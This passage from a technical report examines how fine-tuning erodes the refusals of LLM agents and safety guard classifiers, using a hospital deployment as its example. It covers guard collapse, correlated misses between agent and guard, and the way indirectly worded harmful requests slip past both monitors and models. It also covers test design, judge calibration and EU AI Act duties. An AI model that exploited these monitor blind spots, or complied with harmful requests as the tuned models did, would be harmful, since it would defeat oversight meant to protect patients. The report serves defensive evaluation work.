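Granite Guardian's change is far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts. WildGuard's is borderline. If tuning had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear about 4% of the time (treating the two sets of answers as independent). For Llama Guard, that probability is about 60%, so its rise from 5% to 15% could easily be due to chance.

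These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The study reports no repeated training runs, and another run might have given different results, since Fraser and colleagues found that trivial changes in set-up can alter safety scores.

The paper doesn't state where the 20 test prompts came from. If they came from the 38 harmful prompts in the probe set, FW-SSR had trained the guard to keep its original activations on the same prompts used to test it, and Granite Guardian's 75% would be a poor guide to how it handles new requests. The internal measures, CKA and the separation score, do have this problem because they are computed on the same probe prompts as the penalty.

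### The exact zeros

After tuning, Granite Guardian's separation score, distance between averages and CKA were all 0.00, as was the average cosine similarity between its new and old activations. These results are odd for a light training run. Even a badly damaged network usually responds a little differently to different prompts, and CKA on 64 prompts would normally be well above zero even for unrelated models.

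A numerical fault could explain all of these values. Calculations at low precision can overflow and produce invalid numbers, which some software replaces with zeros. If every activation in the tuned guard was zero, both group averages and the distance between them would be zero. CKA would become zero divided by zero, which programs often report as 0. The guard would also probably write nothing usable, so every output would be ambiguous.

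The 77% figure would then have nothing to do with training. If every new activation is zero, each activation has changed by its full original value, so the share of the change in the 32 directions is just the share of the original activations that lay in those directions.

Anyone with the public model can check this explanation. If the tuned activations were all zero, the starting guard's final-layer activations should have an average length of about 63 (48.64 / 0.77). A very different length would rule the explanation out.

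The version Hossain and colleagues published in June 2026 contains some evidence against a fault. In its plot of the prompts before and after tuning, the distance between the two groups falls from 20.39 to 0.04, which is small but not zero. However, the main results give the starting distance as 12.19. The plot may show a simplified projection, so it isn't conclusive.

The published version has other inconsistencies. It gives Llama Guard's final-layer shift as 45.99 in one place and 54.4 in another. The text also reports that attack success rose in 14 of 22 harm categories, but the accompanying figures show a rise in 11.

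If there was a fault, the comparison with FW-SSR is also misleading. The run with FW-SSR kept most of its refusals, but an ordinary run without the fault might have done so too.

### Other guards that researchers trained further

Several studies have retrained guards on labelled examples, which is closer to what a hospital would do. None found a collapse like Granite Guardian's, though most weren't designed to test for one.

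Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard further on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations labelled for toxicity. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training data to match an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it, so its previous guard training helped it learn a new policy. The team didn't report whether the further-trained model still recognised its original categories.

*AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing that. It used LoRA to retrain Llama Guard on about 11,000 labelled examples. A defensive version counted ambiguous cases as unsafe, and a permissive version counted them as safe. The first three rows of the table give F1, and the last gives the share of 100 requests about critical harms that each version classified correctly.

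| Test | Llama Guard | Defensive version | Permissive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation set | 76 | 68 | 77 |
| ToxicChat | 58 | 64 | 68 |
| The team's own test | 62 | 85 | 76 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 87% | 100% | 98% |

The retrained guards mostly performed as well as before or better, including on two public sets that they hadn't been trained on. The one clear loss was on OpenAI's set, where the defensive version dropped 8 points. A measure that covers all possible blocking thresholds barely changed there (0.845 before, 0.844 after), so the guard still ranked requests by risk about as well as before. The loss probably came from its threshold for calling a request unsafe, and adjusting that threshold might have fixed it. The versions were also given different category lists, so training may not account for all the differences. The defensive version is the Aegis Guard that outscored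 Llama Guard 3 in the tests by Choi and colleagues.

A guard's F1 score after fine-tuning can look reassuring even if the guard now flags everything. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used LoRA to update Llama Guard 3 on attacks it had missed, such as harmful requests in code or in Base64, a way of encoding text. After the updates, the 8-billion-parameter guard had a median F1 of 80 on 954 ordinary prompts. But 640 of those prompts were unsafe, so a guard that flagged every prompt would also score about 80. Every update example was unsafe, which could easily teach a guard to flag everything. The false alarm rate would be needed to tell whether this happened.

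Training a guard on new rules may also make it worse at catching violations of old ones. In *ARGUS*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a model at Tencent that screens advertisements as policies change. A model trained on the old rules caught 85.8% of violations of those rules, while one trained only on examples of the new rules caught 43.2%. Mixing in 40% of the old data raised this to 78.5% and lowered recall on the new rules by only 1.5 points.

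Ji and colleagues call the 43.2% result catastrophic forgetting, but the same model caught only 48.2% before any of this training. If the new-rule training started from that version, there was little to forget. The result still supports keeping old examples in the training mix, because the model needs them either to retain the old rules or to learn them for the first time.

*Aegis2.0* (2025), the successor to *AEGIS*, starts from a general model, as FinGuard does, so its good results don't contradict Hossain and colleagues.

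### An experiment that would decide the matter

The next experiment should train the same three guards on several kinds of data and test each guard in its proper format, with its own category list and instructions.

| Training | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| None, but with the same compression and software | Whether the set-up alone causes faults |
| Alpaca | Whether the original result repeats |
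| Harmless clinical messages, all labelled "safe" | Whether the guard learns to answer "safe" every time |
| Harmful and harmless clinical messages with correct labels | What realistic retraining does |
| The same labelled messages plus general harmful examples | Whether old examples prevent forgetting |
| The same labelled messages with FW-SSR | Whether the remedy helps in realistic use |

Training on harmless clinical messages can affect a guard differently from how it affects an agent. A hospital's ordinary records contain almost nothing harmful, so if staff label them accurately, nearly every label is "safe". A guard could then get an almost perfect training score by answering "safe" to everything. A hospital seems more likely to break its guard this way than by training it on recipes.

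Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) provide a good model for the method in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They fixed their analysis in advance and repeated most conditions 15 times with different random seeds. They also found that 219 of the 1,964 items in a public test set had prompts that appeared in the training data, 34 of them with a different label, and removed the duplicates before testing. However, their results don't show how existing guards respond to retraining, because they made their safety classifiers by fine-tuning small general models.

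The trained classifiers beat a general model with 8 billion weights on data similar to their training data. But on harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, they raised false alarms 27% to 66% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the general model. A hospital that tested only on messages like its training data would have missed this problem, which is why the experiment needs tests from outside the guard's field.

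For every condition, the researchers should report recall and false alarms separately for clinical and general harm, along with the share of outputs that contain a valid verdict. The test prompts must not overlap with FW-SSR's probe set. The researchers should also compare FW-SSR with simpler methods, such as equal weights, a constant λ and a lower learning rate.

If training on Alpaca breaks the guards but training on labelled messages doesn't, guards should not be trained on chat data. If correctly labelled clinical messages repeatedly reduce recall on general harm, hospitals have a real problem. If Granite Guardian keeps working in most Alpaca runs, its original failure was probably due to a fault or an unlucky run.

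Testing the concentration hypothesis would take more than three guards. Before fine-tuning any of them, researchers would count how many directions a simple classifier needs to tell harmful activations from harmless ones in each guard, and use those counts to predict which guards will break. If the hypothesis is right, the guards with the fewest directions should degrade the most, even among guards of similar size. The tests would be inexpensive, because Hossain and colleagues ran their experiments on a single graphics processor.

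### Catching a broken guard

A guard that has failed completely is easy to detect if somebody looks. The harm it does before then depends partly on the software around it. Suppose the hospital's software blocks a message only when the guard's output contains "unsafe". A guard that writes nonsense would then let everything through, and it might be weeks before anyone noticed. If the software instead passes a message only when the output is exactly "safe", the same guard would block everything and staff would complain within minutes. The second design is safer, although the hospital needs a plan for urgent orders when the guard is down.

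The hospital can run these checks after every training run and again whenever it installs or restarts the guard:

| Check | Sign of a broken guard |
|---|---|
| Read the output on a few hundred ordinary messages | Anything other than a valid verdict, such as empty text or a chatty answer |
| Run a fixed set of harmful items that the starting guard caught | Several new misses, or a whole category missed |
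| Run a harmless twin of each harmful item | The same verdict for both twins in most pairs |
| Compare the guard's risk scores before and after training | The scores for harmful and harmless items now overlap, or have all moved up or down |
| Look for invalid or all-zero values in the activations | Any at all |

The fixed set should cover general harms, such as threats and weapons, as well as clinical ones, and it should be kept out of the training data. If the risk scores have all shifted up or all shifted down but harmful items still score higher than harmless ones, a new blocking threshold may be enough. If the two groups' scores overlap, the guard needs retraining or replacement.

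A team that has the guard's weights can easily add CKA and the separation score to its checks, and a sudden drop in either would be a reason to investigate. The team shouldn't use them to decide whether to release a guard, because WildGuard's separation score improved while its refusals fell.

A hospital can also avoid much of the risk by leaving its general guard unchanged and training a second one for clinical problems. If the hospital blocks whatever either guard flags, it keeps its existing protection even if the new guard catches nothing. But it has to run a second model and deal with more false alarms, since each guard adds its own.

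## Testing the tuned agent and guard before release

Partial failures are much harder to notice than a guard that has stopped working. The agent's refusal rate may have fallen from 90% to 85%, or the guard may now miss the same requests that the agent obeys. To find such changes, the hospital has to compare the tuned agent and guard with their earlier versions. It should set the test conditions, choose the requests, decide how many to send and how often, check the scoring by hand, and then test the whole system. A single safety score can't replace these tests, because a tuned model can look safer or less safe than its starting model depending on the test language, the benchmark and the judge.

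### Fixing the comparison with the starting model

Both versions of the agent should get the same requests, system prompt, tools and generation settings, and the same judge should score them. Temperature matters because it controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token.

Fraser and colleagues tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Alpaca and on Dolly, five times each with different random seeds. To measure the effect of temperature, they sent every tuned model the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The tuned Llama models complied more often on average at 0.7, while Mistral showed no clear difference. A hospital that tests at 0 but runs its agent at 0.7 could therefore underestimate how often the agent complies with harmful requests. If users can change the temperature, the hospital should also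 test the lowest and highest settings available to them.

The test language can matter even more. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tuned six small models (0.6 to 4 billion weights) on 1,000 harmless questions and answers. They repeated this in nine languages with three seeds each. Including variations in the settings, the study covered 357 models. They also translated SORRY-Bench, and native speakers corrected the translations. The table shows some of the average rates at which the models complied with harmful requests before and after tuning.

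| Model | Tuning language | Test in English | Test in the tuning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | Same test |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

After the Llama model was tuned in Hindi, its compliance with harmful requests rose by 16 points on the English test but fell by 9 on the Hindi test. The larger Gemma 3 4B generally complied less in English after tuning in another language, but the version tuned in Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Qwen's apparent improvement may reflect damage from tuning, because the model also became less likely to answer harmless requests.

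The size of these effects depends on the training settings. With a gentler version of LoRA, the English-tuned Gemma 1B reached 44.1% instead of 65.5%. The study didn't test English-tuned models in other languages, which is how an English-speaking hospital is most likely to use them. The hospital should still test in every language its patients and staff use, since an English result is a poor guide to the others.

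If a model is hosted, the provider may switch versions during the test or object to the test itself. When Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, used Claude Opus to judge agents' actions, for 50 of 112 batches the service supplied a different version from the one requested. For 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a version field returned with each call, so the hospital should save that field. Fraser and colleagues received a warning from OpenAI about political campaigning, almost certainly because of SORRY-Bench's questions on that subject, and had to drop ten questions. Asking the provider before sending hundreds of harmful requests is sensible.

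### Choosing harmful requests and harmless look-alikes

The hospital needs both general and clinical tests, and it should report each result separately. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a Llama 3.1 8B model tuned on school maths problems became less harmful on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on a selection of requests from the BeaverTails benchmark. Kang and colleagues found that guards performed very differently across harm categories, so an average can hide failures.

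The clinical tests should give the agent tasks that use the hospital's real tools on invented patients. Some tasks should be clearly malicious, such as forging a prescription, but more should involve plausible mistakes, such as an order on the wrong patient's record or a dose ten times too high. Some orders should lack a dose, and the agent should respond by asking for it.

The wording of test requests matters as much as their subject. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping the aim of each the same. In eight attempts at every version, Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt requests at least once, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in softer wording, and 86% of these still produced at least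 one answer that two AI graders both rated as harmful when they compared it with the original request. Most public benchmarks state the harm openly, so a hospital that uses only those may greatly overestimate how often its agent refuses harmful requests.

Each harmful request should also be paired with a similar harmless one. For example, the harmless request might ask the agent to prepare a repeat prescription that Dr Khan has approved, and the harmful one might ask it to prepare the same prescription and mark it as approved when she hasn't seen it. A good agent prepares the first and declines the second.

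Twins are deliberately difficult, so they will cause false alarms more often than messages in daily work. The hospital therefore also needs a few thousand ordinary messages from its own records to estimate how often the system will interrupt staff.

### Repeating the runs

Two kinds of randomness affect the results. Training the same model twice on the same data gives slightly different weights, and asking one model the same question twice can give different answers.

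In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, Llama 1B tuned on Dolly complied with 73% or 82% of harmful requests depending on the random seed, a difference of about 40 requests on a test of 440. They also gave one tuned model the same request more than once, asking it to insult Asian students. It criticised the user for asking in one answer and produced racist abuse in another.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four untuned models 20 times each, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, to measure how often the answers changed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got different labels (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) in different runs. Even at temperature 0, the labels of 5% to 12% of requests changed between seeds, partly because the judge was inconsistent. This rose to 13% to 24% at temperature 1.0. Labels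 were least stable for requests for copyrighted text and most stable for requests about self-harm.

The hospital should collect repeated answers from the model it will release. It doesn't need to train other copies to find out whether this one is safe, but it can't assume the result holds for the next training run, even with identical data and settings. It would need several training runs to support a claim about a method, such as that mixing refusals into the training data makes its agents safer.

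Larsen recommends collecting one answer per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at high ones. This is enough to find the label a model gives most often, but a hospital also needs to know how often the agent obeys harmful requests. If an agent obeys a harmful request in one attempt out of ten, its most common response is a refusal, but a user who tries eight times has a 57% chance of success (1 − 0.9<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.57). The hospital should therefore report the average compliance rate across all attempts and the share of requests that the agent obeyed at least once.

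### How many requests are enough?

Suppose the hospital wants to claim that fewer than 1% of dangerous orders get through. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests would be 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299, so about 300 tests without a failure support the claim at 95% confidence. With one failure, the hospital needs 473 tests in total to make the same claim, and with two it needs 628.

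The 300-test version requires relatively few tests, but it often fails systems that meet the limit. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 300 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. The claim also applies only to orders like those in the test, so 300 small variations on one overdose provide little evidence about wrong-patient orders.

Repeating a few requests many times isn't a substitute for writing more of them. If the team sends *n* different requests *m* times each, and *r* is the correlation between repeated answers to the same request, the results are worth about

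$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent tests. With 60 requests, five repeats and a correlation of 0.8, the 300 answers are worth only about 71. Repeats help the team understand individual requests, but new requests do more to narrow the overall estimate.

Detecting a change takes more tests than ruling out a high failure rate. If the starting model refuses a share *p₁* of harmful requests and the tuned model refuses *p₂*, the number of requests needed for each model is about

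$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a change of this size if it is real. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025, or roughly 680 requests per model. With 100 requests per model, the hospital would detect the fall about one time in five.

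The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. If both models receive the same requests, the team can base the comparison on the requests where they differ, which usually takes fewer tests. For example, if 8% of requests change from refused to obeyed and 3% change the other way, about 340 requests are enough to detect the 5-point fall. The hospital won't know those percentages in advance, so 700 is a safer plan.

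### Checking the judge by hand

Reading thousands of answers is tedious, so most teams have an AI judge score them. The judge's errors can be mistaken for safety drift.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* has the clearest example. It tested four models tuned on five harmless datasets by sending them 1,840 harmful requests and having Llama Guard 3 judge the answers. Before tuning, 27.0% of Qwen3 4B's answers were judged harmful. The share was 48.7% for the most accurate version tuned on multiple-choice science questions and 5.2% for the most accurate version tuned on yes-or-no reading questions. From these figures, the science questions seem to have made the model much less safe and the reading questions much safer.

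However, models tuned to give one-letter or one-word answers also answered harmful requests that way. Llama Guard labelled many of the single letters unsafe, even though a single letter contains no harmful instructions. The paper recommends also measuring perplexity, which is high when a separate language model assigns a text low probability. High perplexity is a rough sign of incoherence. The paper also suggests rewriting the safety tests in the format of the model's new task. For the hospital assistant, that means judging the orders it files as well as its chat replies.

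A refusal judge and a harm judge can disagree even when the answers make sense, because an answer can be safe without being a refusal. In the same study, models usually complied with more requests than they answered harmfully. For Llama 1B, compliance rose during training while harmfulness fell. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, a user asked for insults to use on a relative at Easter dinner. The tuned Llama replied with a harmless remark about the economy, which the refusal judge counted as compliance.

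Adding a second AI judge helps less than a high agreement rate suggests. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1% of answers, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.62 because most answers were refusals. Judges can also make the same mistakes as the models they judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. As a result, a model used as a judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. These studies used general knowledge and reasoning questions, so they show only that the same problem is plausible for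 safety judgments.

The hospital should never use its own guard as the judge. If the output guard and the judge are the same model with the same instructions, the judge will approve almost everything the guard let through, so the measured failure rate will be close to zero no matter how many dangerous orders reach the ordering system.

To check the judge, two clinicians could each label about 200 answers from the starting agent and 200 from the tuned one, without knowing which agent wrote them. The sample should include answers that the judge called safe as well as ones it called unsafe. The team can then estimate *c*, the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and *f*, the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, and correct the reported rate:

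$$\text{true rate}\approx\frac{\text{reported rate}-f}{c-f}$$

Suppose the judge catches 90% of unsafe answers from both agents, but wrongly flags 5% of the starting agent's safe answers and 10% of the tuned agent's, perhaps because the tuned agent writes more tersely. If the judge flags 9% of all the starting agent's answers and 14% of the tuned agent's, correcting for its errors gives unsafe rates of 4.7% and 5.0%. Nearly all of the apparent 5-point rise came from the judge wrongly flagging more of the tuned agent's safe answers. Kim and colleagues advise calibrating a judge separately for each model it scores.

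### When the agent and the guard fail together

A harmful request succeeds only if the agent complies with it and the guards miss it. Suppose the hospital's tuned agent complies with 20% of harmful requests, and its guards together miss 10%. Under the usual argument for layered defences, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, the layers' failure rates multiply, so 2% of harmful requests (0.20 × 0.10) would succeed.

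The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If the agent obeys every request that the guards miss, 10% succeed. In between, the result depends on φ, the correlation between the two kinds of failure:

$$P(\text{both fail})=ab+\varphi\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

Here *a* is the agent's failure rate and *b* is the guards'. For the hospital, this is 2% + 12% × φ. The correlation φ can't exceed 0.67 with these failure rates, which gives the maximum of 10%.

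Karne's experiment is good evidence that the failures overlap, even without an attacker who tries to defeat both. The next table covers the 647 directly worded requests, 71 of which Gemma answered. Karne set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless chat messages. The numbers of requests that got through are calculated from Karne's rounded percentages.

| Guard | Missed, all 647 requests | Missed, the 71 that Gemma answered | Expected to get through if independent | Actually got through |
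|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 23% | 65% | 16 | 46 |
| Qwen3Guard | 11% | 31% | 8 | 22 |
| WildGuard | 12% | 27% | 9 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 26% | 61% | 18 | 43 |

Two to three times as many requests got through as would be expected under independence. The correlations range from about 0.16 to 0.35. If the hospital's agent and guards were correlated to the same degree, about 4% to 6% of harmful requests would succeed, rather than the 2% calculated by simple multiplication.

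Karne's explanation is that the model and the guards both rely on explicit wording as a sign of harm. When Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's internal activations towards those that blunt wording produces, without changing the text, the guard flagged all of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, up from 26%. Karne also tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at all levels of explicitness, which raised its recall on requests that the model answers from 24% to 89%. But adding difficult harmless examples from a standard benchmark taught the guard to ignore indirect harm, so a hospital should check its harmless twins for this side effect.

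Yang's results suggest that different kinds of checks are less likely to miss the same actions than checks of the same kind. Yang tested 174 fixed text-matching rules and four AI judges on 560 agent actions that a safety system should block. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% had 5.2% in common, almost five times the expected 1.1%. This supports using ordinary software to check doses and patient names alongside the AI guard.

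A check can be nearly independent and still weak. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of cloud-computing actions they weren't designed for. Improving a layer also doesn't always help the system. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the AI judges, between them, already blocked every additional action it caught.

### Tuning both on the same data

If a hospital tunes both the agent and the guard on the same records, both can learn the same errors. Suppose the records include many requests to tidy up a patient's notes after an appointment, and a few of these actually ask for a change that would hide a mistake. If staff missed these and marked every request as routine, the agent would learn to make such changes and the guard would learn to label them safe. A harm missing from the records entirely would leave the same gap in both. If the hospital tunes only one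 of them, the other keeps its earlier behaviour and may still catch the problem.

Nobody appears to have tuned an agent and its guard on the same domain data and measured how often they fail together. The nearest evidence is in *Picking on the Same Person*. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) trained small classifiers on German loan records and US census data, each to predict something different, such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. They trained the classifiers either all on the same people's records or each on different people's records from the same source. Sharing records generally increased the number of people who got a wrong prediction from every classifier, though not in every comparison, even though the individual error rates were almost identical.

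In the image experiments, classifiers trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than classifiers built on a shared starting model did. But Kim and colleagues found that language models with the same architecture, or from the same company, agreed more often on wrong answers. These experiments make it plausible that shared data or a shared model family would increase joint failures in a hospital, but they can't show by how much.

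The precautions take fairly little effort. The hospital can use different records for the agent and the guard, have different people label each set, and choose a guard from a different model family. It can then test the combinations of agent and guard to measure the remaining risk.

### Testing the four pairings

The hospital has an old and a new agent, and an old and a new guard. It should send the same harmful requests to all four pairings of agent and guard. In this invented example, the hospital sends 1,000 requests to each pairing, and each cell shows how many succeed.

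| | Old guard (misses 150) | New guard (misses 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent (obeys 100) | 30 | 20 |
| New agent (obeys 200) | 50 | 70 |

The new guard is clearly better when tested alone, and it also improves results for the old agent. With the new agent, however, it lets through 70 harmful requests, compared with 50 for the old guard. The hospital planned to release this pairing, which is the worst of the four, and testing the agent and guard separately would not reveal the problem. If the hospital tested only the old pair and the new pair, it would see the number rise from 30 to 70 but couldn't tell which change caused the increase.

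In this case, the hospital could release the new agent with the old guard while it finds out which requests the new guard misses. It could also run both guards, though this would cause more false alarms. Before acting on the difference between 50 and 70, the team should check how many individual requests changed from blocked to successful and how many changed the other way. A net change of 20 is strong evidence if nearly all the changes go in one direction, but weak evidence if 60 requests changed one way and 40 the other.

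For single questions, the team can save money by running each agent and each input guard once, separately, and combining the results. The output guards have to judge each agent's drafts, because the two agents write different ones. For tasks with tools, the team needs to run every combination of agent and guard live, because when a guard blocks an action, the agent may try to do the same thing another way.

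The team must also decide how to count cases that the guard refers to a person. In Yang's study, one AI judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't. Switching between these two counting methods reversed five of the study's conclusions. The hospital should count a referral as caught only if a clinician will actually see it before the order goes through.

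### Setting the alarm threshold

Because harmful requests are rare, the threshold largely determines how many false alarms staff have to review. If 10 of the next 10,000 requests are harmful, a 2% false alarm rate produces about 200 false alarms. Here are three possible thresholds for the same hypothetical guard.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | False alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
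|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 of 10 | 2% | 200 | 4% |
| Middle | 8 of 10 | 0.5% | 50 | 14% |
| High | 6 of 10 | 0.1% | 10 | 38% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds 20 false alarms for each extra harmful request caught, while moving from the middle to the low one adds 150 for just one more. The low threshold makes sense only if the hospital considers a missed harmful request worse than 150 false alarms. That may be true for fatal overdoses but not for rude messages, so it makes sense to set a different threshold for each type of harm. Staff would also need ten hours to review 200 false alarms at three minutes each.

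Even these figures overstate the guard's benefit. An agent that obeys 20% of harmful requests would refuse about eight of the ten anyway, so the guard can prevent at most about two harmful outcomes. When the team compares thresholds, it should look mainly at the requests that the agent obeys.

Ten harmful requests are far too few for choosing a threshold. The team can estimate the guard's recall from a large set of harmful tests and its false alarm rate from ordinary messages, then combine both with the expected number of harmful requests. With 3,000 ordinary messages, the team could estimate a 2% false alarm rate to within about half a percentage point. It should choose the threshold on one set of messages and confirm it on another.

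The team should compare the old and new guards at the same false alarm rate. Otherwise, a guard can look better at catching harm just because it raises more alarms. The same applies to combinations of guards. In Karne's tests, flagging a request whenever either of two guards flagged it did no better than using the best single guard at the same total false alarm rate.

### Pass and fail rules

The hospital should write down its release rules before these tests begin. The limits below are only examples, and the hospital's clinicians would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

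| What the team measures | Number of tests | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of general harmful requests | 700 for each agent | The 95% interval rules out a fall of more than 5 points |
| Completion of harmful clinical tasks | 700 for each agent | The 95% interval rules out a rise of more than 5 points |
| Refusals of harmless twins | 700 for each agent | The 95% interval rules out a rise of more than 5 points |
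| Dangerous orders sent through the whole system | 300 | None reaches the ordering system |
| Harmful requests that succeed with the new agent and guard | 1,000 for each pairing | The 95% interval rules out a rise of more than 2 points over the old pairing |
| False alarms on ordinary messages | 3,000 | No more than staff have agreed to review |
| Readable answers and valid guard verdicts | All tests | At least 99% |

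The conditions on refusals use the whole interval because a hospital could more easily pass a rule of "no statistically significant change" by running a small test. With 20 requests, hardly any change is significant. The rule in the first row requires the hospital to show that a large fall in refusals is unlikely. If the starting agent refuses 90% of 700 requests, the tuned agent can still pass with a refusal rate up to about 1.7 percentage points lower.

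Yang's study shows why it matters to set such limits in advance. Yang wanted to show that the text-matching rules and the AI judges failed independently, and decided beforehand how strong an association the data would have to rule out. All four pairs had correlations close to zero, but none met that standard, so Yang reported that independence had not been established rather than choosing an easier limit.

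Strict rules will sometimes reject a good system. An agent whose refusals haven't changed would fail the first rule by chance about one time in eight, and six other rules could also reject it. The hospital should decide beforehand whether to allow a second test, how large it will be and how to combine the results, rather than keep repeating the test until the agent passes.

If the agent or guard fails, the team can repair it, but must then run all the tests again on the repaired version. The team should keep a second set of requests unseen until the retest. Otherwise, the repair may fix only the requests that failed, and the system would pass without being any safer on new ones.

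## Who is legally responsible for a fine-tuned model in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most legal duties on providers. A provider develops an AI model or system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer, which only uses a system in its work, has fewer duties.

An organisation that fine-tunes a model can become the provider of the model itself, or the provider of a high-risk system that contains it. Each role has its own legal test and consequences. A hospital that tunes an open model on its own records may well be the provider of a high-risk system, though it will almost certainly not become the model's provider.

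### The one-third rule for models

The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks well. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeded 10<sup>23</sup>. An organisation that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is a modification that used more than one-third of the original training compute.

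Developers don't always publish that figure. If a modifier doesn't know it and can't estimate it, the threshold is one-third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for models with systemic risk and one-third of 10<sup>23</sup> for others, according to the law firm Freshfields. In the Act, systemic risk means a danger specific to the most advanced models.

A common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

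where the parameters are the model's weights. The 6 stands for about two operations per weight to process each token and four to calculate the update. Suppose the hospital tunes an 8-billion-parameter model that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The hospital has 8,000 examples of 500 tokens each and passes through them three times, which makes 12 million tokens.

| | Tokens | Operations |
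|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Fallback threshold | 690 billion | 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| The hospital's tuning | 12 million | 5.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

The threshold is about 400,000 times the compute used in the hospital's run, and the fallback threshold is nearly 60,000 times that compute. LoRA would use even less compute because it skips updates to the frozen weights. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines don't specify whether compute from successive modifications is added together. Even if it is, the hospital could repeat this run every week for about 8,000 years before reaching the threshold.

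The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission also treats the one-third figure as indicative, so a smaller modification could in principle count. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission expects few modifiers to qualify now and more in future.

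### Does the threshold measure the right thing?

The amount of compute used for fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much it changes a model's safety. Guo and colleagues removed most of an 8-billion-parameter model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples for five passes. At 200 tokens per example, that is 100,000 tokens, about one 50-millionth of the threshold for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that organisations that fine-tune models can compromise their safety features, which can make rules for the original developers ineffective. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), who work in legal compliance, add in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that the threshold may miss modifications that use little compute but change a model's risks, and that modifiers may struggle to estimate the original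 compute.

Replacing compute with a direct measurement wouldn't solve this. A model that has lost its refusals is no more general or capable than before, and a small model can't normally have systemic risk as the Act defines it. The hospital's model could therefore stop refusing altogether without clearly meeting any of the three criteria.

There are still good reasons for the threshold. An engineer can check it in a minute. If the test were instead a significant fall in refusals, an organisation might have to send 700 harmful requests to each version of its model to find out which duties it had, and the answer could change with the benchmark, the language or the judge. Such a test would also burden small firms. Model-sharing sites already hold thousands of fine-tunes, and many of the developers probably have no legal department.

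Model providers' duties also include little that would detect a loss of refusals. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. An organisation that becomes a provider by fine-tuning a model has to document only its changes and new data. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models for danger. A lower threshold would therefore require many more hospitals to document their models, but not to test refusals.

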